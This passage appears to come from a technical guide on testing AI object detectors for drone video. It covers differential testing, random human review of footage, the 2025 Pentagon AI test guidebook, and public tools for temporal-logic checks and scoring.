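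To find such objects, the team needs a source of information outside the detector, such as a different model or another sensor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe differential testing, in which testers run several models on the same input and investigate any disagreement. Kang and colleagues compared camera detections with lidar detections on driving data, and at least one model was wrong in 98% of the 50 disagreements they sampled. The drone team could use a thermal camera, which might reveal a person in scrub at dusk.

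Two models can still miss the same object, and this is most likely when the object is small or unlike anything in their training data. The team should therefore also have people watch randomly chosen footage in full, including footage without alerts. If they watch 100 one-minute clips from different flights and find nothing that the detector missed, up to about 3% of such minutes could still contain a missed object, by the same rule for zero failures.

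### The 2025 Pentagon guidebook and public tools

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is written for US government teams that test AI systems during development. Like this procedure, it starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend on the training data in complex ways.

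Several of its recommendations match steps described here. It calls for testers to help write testable requirements, evaluate the datasets as well as the models, and help decide how people will use the system. For the drone team, this last task means deciding how many false alarms an operator can handle. It also recommends formal methods, or mathematically rigorous checks, as a supplement to physical tests. Temporal logic rules are a limited example, since they can show that recorded output broke a requirement but cannot prove that future output will meet it.

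The guidebook covers AI systems in general, so a video team has to add the video-specific details. One figure shows a classifier's performance in a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against reported ones. That table would count the 30 frames in which the classifier labeled the car a "truck", but would not show whether they formed one long error or 30 separate one-frame errors. The guidebook also leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions, which matters to anyone testing a video-language model.

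Public software covers parts of the procedure:

| Tool | What it does | Needs ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| OMG, from Kang and colleagues | runs model assertions written in Python | no |
| PerceMon | checks temporal-logic rules while a system runs | no |
| STPL toolbox, from Hekmatnejad and colleagues | checks temporal-logic rules on recorded output or on labels | no |
| NIST's ActEV scoring software | measures misses at a fixed rate of false alarms | yes |
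| CleverHans, ART and Foolbox | generate inputs designed to fool a model | usually |

The STPL toolbox is a good place to start because it can check the team's labels before any detector runs. On one KITTI sequence of 390 images, it found three inconsistent labels in less than two seconds. Tools for fooling models are a lower priority unless someone may try to hide from the drone.

These tools don't choose the clips or define what counts as a failure. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that most research concerns the model alone, and much less covers the complete system or testing after it enters service. The guidebook calls for testing throughout development, so the drone team should automate the test and rerun all 100 clips after every update. Developers who see those results each time will gradually tune the detector to the same clips, so the team keeps a separate set of flights hidden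 from them until the final version is ready.
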